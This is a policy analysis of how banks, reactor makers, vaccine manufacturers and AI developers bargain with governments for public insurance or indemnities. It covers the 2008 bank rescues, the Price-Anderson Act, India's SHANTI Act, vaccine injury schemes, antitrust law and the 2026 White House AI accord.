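Woll compares pairs of countries that looked similar at the start, including France and Germany. France's six largest banks joined the state in creating a company that borrowed for the whole industry with a public guarantee. The banks owned 66 percent of it and the state owned 34 percent. Germany ran its scheme through a government fund. France used public support equal to about 6 percent of its GDP, and Germany about 10 percent. By May 2011, France had made €2.4 billion and Germany had lost €16.6 billion.

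Denmark and Ireland both had housing booms that collapsed, and both promised their banks support worth more than twice their national income, mostly as guarantees. Danish banks had set up a joint association in 2007 to help members in trouble. They agreed to contribute about €4.7 billion towards losses and fees in exchange for an unlimited state guarantee of deposits. The Irish state ran its guarantee without a comparable industry body.

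| | Denmark | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Support promised, as a share of GDP | 256% | 330% |
| Support used, as a share of GDP | 67% | 270% |
| Result for the public budget by May 2011 | Gain of 0.3% of GDP | Loss of more than 22% of GDP |

The figures fit Woll's argument, but they can't show how much of the difference was due to the joint association. Irish banks had lent property developers the equivalent of roughly two thirds of gross national product, and construction and property made up 75 percent of all loans at Anglo Irish Bank. An industry association would have struggled to cover losses on that scale. Banks may also be more willing to share losses when they expect them to be small.

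The sums also depend heavily on the cutoff date. Woll puts the German loss at €16.6 billion up to May 2011, while Culpepper and Reinke put it at $55 billion up to the end of 2012.

### Which explanation fits better

The French and German cases don't show which explanation is right, because both explanations predict what happened there. French banks depended on France and also organised together. In Germany, Deutsche Bank was able to stay out, and the industry produced no joint solution.

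The American case fits Culpepper and Reinke's account better than Woll's. Woll's account implies that the American banks' failure to organise a rescue of Lehman should have helped them, yet a month later the government got all nine banks into its own plan. The failure may still have helped them by making the Treasury so anxious for a quick agreement that it offered them cheap capital.

Ireland fits Woll's account better. Culpepper and Reinke's explanation depends on a healthy bank that can refuse, so it explains little about a country where several of the largest banks needed rescuing. Their evidence from France also complicates the idea that the French banks organised themselves. They quote someone involved, interviewed by Woll, who said that the healthiest bank "got its arm twisted". If so, France had a joint scheme partly because its government could force a reluctant bank to join.

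Culpepper and Reinke therefore better explain whether a government can make a strong company take part. Woll's argument bears more on what an industry contributes once the government needs its help. On both accounts, a bank gains when it can stay out with little harm to itself. A public insurance pool for AI would have the same problem if the safest or richest developers could opt out and leave the others to share the losses with the state.

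This appears to conflict with the bargaining model, in which developers that can replace one another gain by negotiating together. But the developers in the model act together to refuse a deal, whereas the Danish banks did so to share losses. Governments have reason to want an industry body that collects contributions, but it might also let developers threaten a joint refusal later.

### What carries over to AI developers

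An American developer dealing with Washington is probably closer to Wells Fargo than to HSBC, because it depends heavily on the American market and on permission to export. In a small foreign market, the same developer would be closer to HSBC.

Paulson could also rely on existing powers. Bank regulators can declare a bank short of capital, and even a healthy bank has reason to fear such a finding during a panic. No American regulator can yet declare a frontier developer underinsured. The federal government has other ways to hurt a developer, as the export controls of June 2026 showed, but using them to enforce an insurance scheme would be much easier to challenge in court.

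The biggest difference is time. A bank that loses its lenders' confidence can run out of money in days. A developer without cover can usually keep operating while it negotiates, unless investors or customers insist on insurance. The government can wait too, because the economy won't collapse within days if the two sides haven't agreed on a premium. Slower talks would let officials estimate each developer's risk, which the Treasury had little time to do for the nine banks, but would also give developers months to lobby. Culpepper and Reinke found that lobbying didn't explain the terms of 2008, but they warn against assuming that power works the same way in a crisis as in ordinary politics, so their finding may not apply to a law that takes a year to pass.

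Warrants would also work less well with AI developers. The Treasury received its warrants when bank shares were cheap, and it gained as they recovered. A government that took warrants during an AI boom would pay closer to full price. It would profit if the companies prospered, but after a catastrophe the warrants would probably be worthless just when it had to pay the victims.

However, the effect of charging everyone the same price doesn't depend on a panic. In the earlier bargaining example, a large company that could insure itself gained only $10 billion a year from public cover, while a startup gained $30 billion. If joining is voluntary and both must pay the same premium, it can't exceed $10 billion without the large company opting out. The startup then keeps at least $20 billion of its gain, even if the startup is the riskier of the two.

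## How a few suppliers won public indemnities for nuclear plants and vaccines

Reactor and vaccine makers have asked governments for protection against injury claims, which is closer to an AI backstop than the capital given to the banks rescued in 2008. There were few of these makers, and the governments they dealt with badly wanted their products.

### General Electric and the American law of 1957

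The American government owned every reactor in the country until 1954, when a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and run their own. The act left those companies to bear the cost of an accident. In *Nuclear Power*, Green (1973) recalls a tacit understanding that nobody would raise the liability problem until the act had passed, in case doing so alarmed the public. Green had helped to draft the act as a lawyer at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Industry executives met to discuss the problem within weeks of the president signing the act. Green calls this sequence "gamesmanship".

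The companies disagreed about how badly they needed protection. When the AEC asked them in 1955, according to the official history *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), General Electric, one of the two main reactor makers, wanted legislation at once. Westinghouse, the other, and several electricity companies were willing to wait. One of these electricity companies, Consolidated Edison, told Congress that year that a lack of insurance would not hold up its plans. In March 1956, shortly after two congressmen introduced bills to protect the industry, Consolidated Edison's president said the company would build its reactor but would not fuel it without cover.

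Private insurers had by then offered about $60 million of cover per plant, four times what any American factory had been able to buy. A 1957 AEC study, which relied on extreme assumptions, estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. A Westinghouse vice-president told Congress that the company could not risk its financial stability for "a relatively small project".

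The AEC's staff thought the case for public cover should depend on whether the industry would go ahead without it, rather than on new technical evidence about the risk. That made the companies' own statements the main evidence, so the companies had a reason to sound reluctant.

The government could have built nuclear plants itself, and in 1956 Democrats proposed that the AEC build several commercial-sized ones. Industry's request for help strengthened their argument, because if taxpayers had to take the risk, perhaps they should own the plants too. The Senate passed the bill by 49 votes to 40, but the House sent it back to committee by 203 to 191, and President Eisenhower said he would have vetoed it anyway. The AEC knew how to run reactors, so the obstacle to building its own plants was political. After the House vote, the Democrats let the indemnity bill lapse for the year.

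In 1957 General Electric told Congress that it would leave the nuclear business unless a law limited its liability. The Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the industry, adds that the company threatened to stop work on Dresden, an early commercial plant near Chicago. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. The Department of Energy (2021) attributes the law to the prospect that "private industry might withdraw".

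The act required each operator of a large plant to carry all the private insurance available, then $60 million. The government added a $500 million indemnity, and nobody was liable for anything beyond the combined $560 million. The protection covered anyone who might be liable, including the reactor's manufacturer, so General Electric was fully protected under agreements that the operators signed and paid for.

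A congressional aide suggested the $500 million figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion, and it had no technical basis. The AEC had asked for an unlimited indemnity, but Senator Clinton Anderson doubted that Congress would sign "a blank check" and remarked that an industry unhappy with $500 million might end up with nothing.

The law also cancelled the suppliers' liability above this limit, so the limit cost them nothing and left potential victims to bear the remaining losses. After a $7 billion accident, the fund would have paid victims about 8 cents for each dollar of property damage, with nothing left for deaths or injuries unless Congress voted more money.

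The AEC's staff wanted to charge each operator only $100 to cover paperwork, because they thought nobody could estimate the risk well enough to price it. The Bureau of the Budget insisted on a real fee, since free cover would be a subsidy. General Electric's threat helps explain why the indemnity existed, but ignorance about the risk probably explains the flat fee better.

By 1965 the country had over a million kilowatts of nuclear capacity, and no plant accident had injured the public. Congress had set the government's power to offer new indemnities to expire in 1967, hoping that insurers could take over by then. But every industry witness said the threat of liability was still a deterrent, and Congress extended the law for ten years. At the urging of Congress, however, insurers raised their cover to $74 million, reducing the government's share to $486 million. According to a White House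 memo in the Ford Library (1975), the next extension provided for a gradual transfer of the indemnity to private sources.

### India's fifteen-year wait

India's 2010 nuclear liability law was harder on suppliers. A plant's operator paid victims up to a cap and could then recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls this exposure a key reason why foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the market. CSIS's *Back in Play* describes a 2015 attempt to solve the problem with a special insurance pool, which failed largely because the companies disliked the price and would still have faced some liability.

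India's parliament changed the rule in December 2025 by passing the SHANTI Act, which the president approved the same month, according to news reports cited by Oak and Budhwar (2026). Energetica India's *India's SHANTI Act* explains that section 16 lets an operator recover from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it or if somebody caused the damage intentionally. A supplier with enough leverage to get the law changed can probably also keep a recovery clause out of its contracts.

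The government now backs the operators instead. Total compensation for an accident has a ceiling of 300 million special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or roughly $410 million. The operator pays up to its own cap and the government pays the difference. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) notes that the cap for the largest reactors has doubled to 30 billion rupees. Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025* puts the caps at $340 million for the largest reactors and $11 million for the smallest. The government's share could therefore be about $70 million for the largest reactors and $400 million for the smallest. Like the American indemnity fee, the caps depend on a reactor's size, not on how safely its operator runs it.

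Rathore (2026) objects in *Shared Liability* that the old rule gave suppliers a financial reason to make safe equipment. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* says the new law also bars ordinary damages suits against operators.

The suppliers had to forgo sales for fifteen years to get these terms. India could hold out that long because it had reactors of its own design and a Russian supplier willing to build there. Holding out later became harder. The government wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047, and an article carried by both The Wire and South First points to difficult trade talks in which the Trump administration was demanding more business for American companies. India's ruling party had opposed weakening the supplier rule in 2010, when it was out of power.

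### Swine flu vaccine in vats

In February 1976 a flu strain similar to the one that killed about 20 million people in 1918 appeared among army recruits in New Jersey. The federal government decided to vaccinate the whole population before winter, and four companies could make the vaccine. *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), an audit for Congress, reports that the companies threatened to stop production and withhold doses already made unless somebody dealt with their liability.

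Their insurers had refused to cover the vaccine. One insurance official estimated that defending groundless claims alone could cost between $9.5 billion and $25 billion. The manufacturers' record suggested a much smaller risk. From 1970 to 1975, they had distributed over 70 million doses of flu vaccine, faced fewer than 20 claims, and settled none for more than $26,000. At that rate, 200 million doses would lead to fewer than 60 claims and at most about $1.5 million in settlements.

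The manufacturers worried more about the courts than about the vaccine. Judges had begun to hold vaccine makers liable, even without negligence, when patients had not been warned of the risks, and nobody could be sure that busy public clinics would warn every patient.

Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) describe the negotiations in *The Swine Flu Affair*. At a hearing in June, Congressman Henry Waxman asked whether insurers were using a possible pandemic to "blackmail the American people into paying higher insurance rates". Meanwhile, the manufacturers kept producing vaccine but left 100 million doses in vats, several weeks of work from being usable. This let them hold out at little expense, because they could still sell the vaccine if they got their terms.

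After more hearings, some of them televised, the insurers proposed three insurance pools. Only one proposal was complete, and its price was extremely high. When manufacturers showed interest anyway, its sponsors could not find enough insurers in America or abroad to cover losses above $12.5 million per company. On July 30 the insurers said they would not cover the vaccine on any terms.

Two days later, the press began reporting a deadly respiratory illness among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. Swine flu remained a possible cause for four days, until laboratory tests ruled it out on August 5. By then a bill was already moving through Congress. The Senate passed it on August 10, the House approved it before its members had copies of the text, and President Ford signed it on August 12.

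Under the new law, anyone injured by the vaccine had to claim against the government. The government could recover its costs from a manufacturer that had been negligent or had broken its contract. To cover that risk, the manufacturers set aside $10 million and bought $220 million of insurance for a premium of $8.65 million, but the government reimbursed them for both.

The government's right to recover its costs was therefore weaker than it looked. The first $18.65 million it recovered would only have returned its own money. Its scientists had also tested every batch for safety, which would have made negligence harder to prove. Congressional budget analysts expected the government to recover $2.58 million from everyone involved, so the insurers who took part stood to keep almost the entire premium.

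No epidemic came, and fewer than a quarter of Americans received the vaccine. Officials halted the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. By the end of March 1977, claims exceeded $300 million. Even if only a tenth of that proved justified, the cost would be twenty times what the manufacturers' claims record had suggested for a much larger campaign. The highest insurance estimate was probably far too high, but the insurers were right that past claims were a poor guide to the cost.

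### Childhood vaccines and the tax of 1987

By the mid-1980s, some vaccine makers had gone beyond threats and left the market. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court described how this happened with DPT, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. Manufacturers faced nine lawsuits over DPT between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

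Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. People injured by a listed vaccine must first apply to a federal compensation programme, which does not require them to prove fault. They can sue the manufacturer only afterwards, and on narrower grounds than before. A tax on each dose, which Congress added in 1987, pays for injuries from vaccines given since October 1988. The general budget paid for injuries from earlier vaccinations, and Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reports that Congress raised that funding from $80 million to $110 million a year in 1993.

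The vaccine tax is the closest thing in these cases to a risk-based premium. According to the U.S. *Senate Report 105-33*, the original rates reflected how likely each vaccine was to cause injury and how severe that injury might be. In 1997 Congress replaced them with a single rate of 75 cents. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of tax* (2021) applies that rate once for each disease a combined vaccine covers.

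| Vaccine | Tax per dose before the change | Tax per dose after it |
|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus (DPT) | $4.56 | $2.25 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) | $4.44 | $2.25 |
| Polio | $0.29 | $0.75 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus only | $0.06 | $1.50 |

The Senate committee that proposed the change said that a single rate would be simpler and that medical researchers believed there was too little evidence to support such fine distinctions between vaccines. The committee also wanted the scheme to cover three newer vaccines, which would otherwise have needed their own rates.

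Saving public money was probably another reason, because the federal government was a large buyer of vaccines and so paid much of the tax. The health department had proposed a flat rate of 51 cents in 1995. Pink Sheet's *Vaccine excise tax flat rate proposed by HHS would reduce industry payments* reports that this would have saved $46.8 million in a year on vaccines for a single federal programme. It would also have halved what the industry paid. President Clinton's budget proposed the same rate in 1997, according to *Vaccine Prices Should Drop* (1997).

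Administrative ease and the government's own costs explain the change better than pressure from suppliers. The idea came from a department that would save money, and Congress then set the rate almost 50 percent higher than the department had requested. The tax on the diphtheria and tetanus vaccine rose 25-fold, an increase its makers are unlikely to have requested. Makers of DPT and MMR did benefit, and a committee report would probably not record any lobbying by them. But manufacturers could pass much of the tax on to their customers, so they had less reason to fight over it than if they had borne it all themselves.

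The old tax also rewarded safety less than its rates suggest. It varied by type of vaccine, so every manufacturer of a given type paid the same rate. The tax was $4.56 on any vaccine with a pertussis component, including newer versions with fewer side effects, so a company that made its pertussis vaccine safer saved no tax.

The committee decided to abolish risk-based rates before it asked the Treasury to study whether the science would support them. An AI backstop would begin with even less evidence about losses, so officials might well choose a flat premium without any developer asking for one.

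### Covid-19 contracts

When Covid-19 arrived, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 already let the US health secretary shield the makers of emergency vaccines and medicines from lawsuits, except over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Injured people apply instead to a federal fund, which has paid out very little. ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* reports that the fund had found 92 claims eligible and paid 51 of them, for a total of almost $6.5 million across all the emergency products it covers.

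Many other governments gave similar protection in their purchase contracts. The European Union bargained for all its members, which gave it far more buying power than any of them had alone, but it still agreed that member states would indemnify manufacturers for some claims.

Argentina tried to keep more liability with the companies. Its 2020 vaccine law protected manufacturers except in cases of negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and Pfizer would not sell on those terms. Argentina was able to hold out for months because it had Russian, Chinese and AstraZeneca vaccines. In July 2021 the government removed the negligence exception by decree, and Pfizer agreed to supply 20 million doses.

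### The five cases compared

| Case | Suppliers | What they threatened or did | Urgency | What they got | What the public got or kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, 1957 | Two main makers | One said it would leave | Years to spare | No liability above $560 million, and an indemnity for most of the rest | Private plants, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund |
| Indian reactors, 2010–2025 | A handful of foreign makers | Most stayed away | Low at first, then rising | No liability except by contract or for intentional damage | A higher cap for operators of the largest reactors, and a better chance of foreign investment |
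| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Four | Threatened to stop production and withhold doses | Weeks | The government handled all claims and paid for their insurance | Vaccine, and a right to recover costs after negligence |
| DPT vaccine, 1986 | One of three left | Two had already withdrawn | High, after a shortage | Claims go to a public programme first | Steadier supply, and compensation without proof of fault |
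| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020–2021 | A few | Would not sell without protection | Extreme | Immunity or indemnities | Fast supply, and usually the right to sue over wilful misconduct |

Suppliers won protection in all five cases, even where the government had years to decide. But the comparison probably exaggerates the suppliers' power, because an industry that asked for an indemnity and got nothing would leave less of a record. Urgency seems to have affected how carefully legislators examined the terms more than whether they granted protection. Congress debated reactor liability for two years but passed the swine flu law in less than two weeks.

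No supplier in these cases paid a premium based on its own record. This matters for AI proposals that copy nuclear law, such as the one in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025).

### Keeping the right to sue

A government that indemnifies a company usually wants to exclude the worst behaviour, but an exclusion can hurt victims more than the company. The AEC's first bill in 1956 would have withheld the indemnity after bad faith, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. If a reckless operator had caused a huge accident, its victims would have had to share whatever the operator owned. Members of Congress sharply criticised how little the bill did for victims, and the law they passed covered nuclear accidents however they happened.

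The swine flu law was a better approach because the government paid victims regardless of what the manufacturer had done, but kept the right to recover the money from a negligent manufacturer. An AI backstop could work the same way, as long as the government did not also pay for the developer's liability insurance.

Governments could also have kept more of this right than they did. The four manufacturers of 1976 said they did not expect protection from their own negligence, whereas Pfizer insisted on that protection in Argentina. A right to sue only over wilful misconduct is worth much less, because most accidents involve carelessness and few companies intend to cause harm.

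### Unable to insure, or unwilling to continue?

Suppliers in each case said they could not continue without protection. This combines the claim that they could not buy insurance with the claim that they would leave without protection. A company that truly cannot buy insurance may still be bluffing about leaving, because it can carry on uninsured and risk bankruptcy, as many companies do.

The best evidence that insurance is unavailable is insurers turning down a high price. In 1976 at least some vaccine manufacturers were interested in an extremely expensive policy, but its sponsors could not find enough insurers to support it, which is hard to explain as a bluff by the manufacturers. The American nuclear insurers also reached a real limit, though it was somewhat flexible: they found another $14 million in coverage per plant when Congress pressed them in 1965. The Indian case is less clear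 because suppliers there rejected an insurance pool partly over its cost.

Whether a supplier would leave is harder to know in advance, but giving up revenue is much better evidence than testimony. The two DPT manufacturers and the reactor companies that stayed out of India gave up revenue. General Electric never had to, because Congress gave it what it wanted. The swine flu manufacturers did not really give up revenue either, since they kept making vaccine throughout the dispute.

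Comparing companies that face the same risk also helps. Westinghouse was willing to wait in 1955 when General Electric was not, which suggests that General Electric's need was less absolute than it claimed. Consolidated Edison changed its mind just after the bills appeared, which looks like bargaining, although by then the company had also learned how little cover insurers would offer. In 1965, after eight years without a serious accident, the industry insisted that it still needed the law. This is weaker evidence of a bluff, because reactors had grown and the AEC told Congress that the worst accident could now do even more damage.

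General Electric's threat was also believable because reactors were a small part of its business. It could have abandoned them and kept selling its many other products, whereas a reactor accident might have ruined the whole company. Vaccine makers with other drugs to sell were in a similar position. Among AI developers, this describes Alphabet or Microsoft better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have no other large business.

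General Electric and the swine flu manufacturers also made their threats before anyone had used their products. Frontier AI developers already sell their systems with little insurance, which suggests they would keep selling them without a backstop, at least until they faced a large claim or pressure from a nervous investor.

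## How developers could bargain as a group and why the result tends to be flat

A government would find it much harder to ignore a refusal by all the developers than a refusal by one. But the developers would first have to agree on what to ask for, and American competition law limits what they can do together to get it.

### Ways to reach a common position

Developers could most obviously bargain through a trade body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on technical safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Broader technology associations lobby for many of the same companies. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a draft bill to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology firms, praised the bill (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US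 House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*).

Developers can also write the technical details of a policy together. A backstop would need a definition of a catastrophic AI event, a list of safety controls and some way to measure risk, and developers employ far more people who could draft these than the government does. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's AI task force, said in November that he was working with several AI companies on shared industry standards. If a backstop later adopted those standards as its safety conditions, the covered companies would have helped write their own terms.

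A third channel is a joint promise to the government. Fifteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

Companies can align without contacting each other. One developer might say publicly that it would never pay more than a certain premium, and the others might then say the same. This is lawful if each decides for itself, but outsiders may find it hard to distinguish from a secret agreement. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. In one, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote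 that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. In another, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea for the Trump AI accord after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, describes how Zuckerberg circulated a draft and how Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, gathered support for it. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. This took about a week.

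In the one-page accord, the companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. The accord set no penalties or deadlines.

The deadlines came in December, after the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of them agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
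|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

These terms are flat. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same duties and dates as OpenAI, whose models broke into another company's systems in July. The terms are also lenient, since they remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

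The steps in the accord may not stay voluntary. Its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A legislature in a hurry might well start from a text that the industry has already accepted.

The accord shows more about how companies reach a common position than about how they use leverage. It involved no public money, and the administration already preferred self-regulation, so the companies did not have to persuade it. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although they attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

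### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

Competitors may still lobby together. A group of railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act does not stop companies from jointly asking for a law, even one meant to damage their competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to lobbying executive officials. This rule, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, does not protect sham petitioning, in which companies use the process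 itself to harm a rival and do not care about the result.

The doctrine also doesn't protect a joint refusal to supply the government. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly represented poor defendants. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour out of court. On September 6 most of them stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. The courts came close to a crisis, and within about two weeks the city raised the rate to $35 an hour for all work.

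In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a group of trial lawyers had illegally fixed prices. The lawyers had argued that they only wanted a new law, as the railways had in an earlier case. The Court replied that any harm to trucking companies in that case would have come from the laws the railways wanted, whereas the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to get their law.

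Nobody has tested these rulings on a backstop, but they suggest how courts would treat various kinds of joint action.

| What developers do together | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Ask Congress for a flat fee or a low cap | Lawful lobbying |
| Warn Congress that investment will fall without cheap cover | Lawful lobbying |
| Agree to withhold services from the government until it cuts the premium | Probably illegal, as in the 1990 case |
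| Agree that nobody will buy voluntary cover above a certain price | Probably illegal, but less certain, because the developers are buying from the government |
| Decline the cover separately, with no agreement | Lawful |

In the earlier bargaining model, developers gained from bargaining jointly because they could threaten to all walk out at once. American law lets them ask for cheap cover together but not threaten a joint walkout. They could not easily defend the threat on safety grounds either. Felstead describes *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Courts would probably reject a similar argument from developers who jointly withheld their systems because uninsured AI was too dangerous.

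The legal limit is weaker in practice than it looks. Developers can lawfully predict that the industry will shrink, and officials may hear this as a threat. The law can also be slow, as when the lawyers got their raise in two weeks and the Supreme Court ruled against them more than six years later.

Enforcement could also be awkward. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. He is also a vice chair of the AI task force and attended its December meeting. If the task force ever negotiated a backstop, he might want to reach a deal with the companies he was supposed to police. State attorneys general could still sue because, as Felstead notes, federal enforcement decisions do not bind them.

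Other countries may have less protection, because American antitrust law mostly ignores export agreements that do not harm trade in the United States. If American developers jointly refused to serve a small country until it offered them cheap cover, that country might have to rely on its own competition law.

### What an exemption for safety work would change

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can agree to slow development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust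 Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than people in the debate suggest.

Just Security reports that because the law is so unclear, company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers about security problems.

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a narrower exemption in July 2026. Their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information about serious AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model to reduce such a risk, if they first notified the Justice Department. In court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was essentially their only purpose.

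A joint demand for a cheaper backstop would fail that test, because its purpose is to save money. But the bill may leave a gap, because its express ban on boycotts and price-fixing applies to its provisions on sharing information and not to those on joint delays. If several developers postponed their next models for a plausible safety reason while negotiating a backstop, they would have to convince a court that the negotiations had almost nothing to do with the delay, which would be hard to prove or disprove.

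The bill would also keep the companies' notice from the public and let the government use it only to seek a court order against them. Officials negotiating the backstop might therefore be unable to use its contents. Congress could fix this by applying the ban on boycotts to joint delays and stating that the exemption never covers talks about insurance or public money.

### Why a group asks for equal terms

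Any group that wants risk-based premiums has to decide which members are riskiest. Each developer would probably favour the measure that made it look safest. One might want to count past accidents, another the number of users, and another the results of tests on its own models. If every member has to agree, the group can avoid this dispute by settling on an equal fee.

A majority of developers would not always vote for equal terms. Suppose that three developers have expected losses of $4 billion, $12 billion and $14 billion a year, and that their fees must cover the total. An equal fee would be $10 billion each, so the two riskier developers would vote for it. If the losses were $5 billion, $6 billion and $19 billion, the equal fee would be the same, but two developers would vote against it. In practice, developers would not know these figures, and one that is unsure of its own ranking may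 prefer the equal fee as the safer choice.

An equal fee also lets developers keep sensitive information from each other. To rank themselves by risk, they would have to share accident records, test results and perhaps the size of their likely liabilities. Rivals could exploit that information, and sharing some of it could break competition law. Rules against collusion may therefore push developers towards demanding an equal fee.

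Equal terms are also easy to defend in public, because no company has to explain why it deserves a lower fee than its rivals. Zuckerberg described the accord as something that "the whole industry could come to".

The discount from bargaining jointly can keep even the safest developer in the group. In the earlier bargaining example, the three developers' expected losses could be $4 billion, $10 billion and $16 billion a year. The safest pays $7 billion if it bargains alone. If all three refuse to operate without a joint deal, the state covers them for free and also pays them a total of $5 billion. An equal split gives each about $1.7 billion, so the safest is almost $9 billion better off than it would be alone. It could get another $6 billion if the split fully reflected risk, but it would lose the $9 billion gain if demanding that split broke up the group.

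If the group can't win a discount, an equal split gives the safest company a reason to leave. Suppose the state knows that all three companies would carry on without cover, so they pay $45 billion in total whether they bargain jointly or separately. The safest would pay $12 billion alone but $15 billion under an equal split, so it would leave. In this example, a flat price holds the group together only if it also includes a discount.

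### What pulls the group apart

Some developers need a backstop more than others. The largest technology companies can insure themselves, while a startup may need public cover to reassure its investors. Developers also differ in when they plan to sell shares to the public. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company about to sell shares may accept worse terms to settle the matter quickly, which would weaken the bargaining position of developers that could wait.

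Foreign revenue could divide developers as it divided the banks in 2008. One that earned most of its money outside the United States might hold out for a better offer after the others had signed.

Developers also want different things from the government. Amodei has called for slower development and wants the state to be able to block dangerous models. Nvidia sells chips to other AI companies, so a safety condition that delayed those companies' models could reduce its sales. The two might agree on a low premium but would find it much harder to agree on strict conditions. A joint proposal would therefore probably name a specific price but leave the safety conditions vague.

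Safer developers have good reason to want risk-based charges, because a flat fee makes them subsidise riskier rivals. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout gives another reason: a serious accident at one developer would damage the whole industry's reputation. A careful company gains if higher premiums push a careless one to improve. But the careful company would have to trust the assessor to recognise how careful it is, and a low flat fee might still cost it less than an accurate risk-based one.

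A government can exploit these differences by offering one developer a deal the others haven't agreed to. A developer that then holds out alone may gain little, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### What developers sought on liability in 2026

The largest developers have not taken a common position on liability. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for very large harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published its safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

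The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported was in one way more favourable to developers than the nuclear law of 1957. That law limited what companies owed, but it also created a fund for victims and charged operators a fee. The Illinois bill would have protected developers without a fund or a fee. It would have shielded a merely careless developer from liability, much as Pfizer insisted on protection from liability for its own negligence in Argentina.

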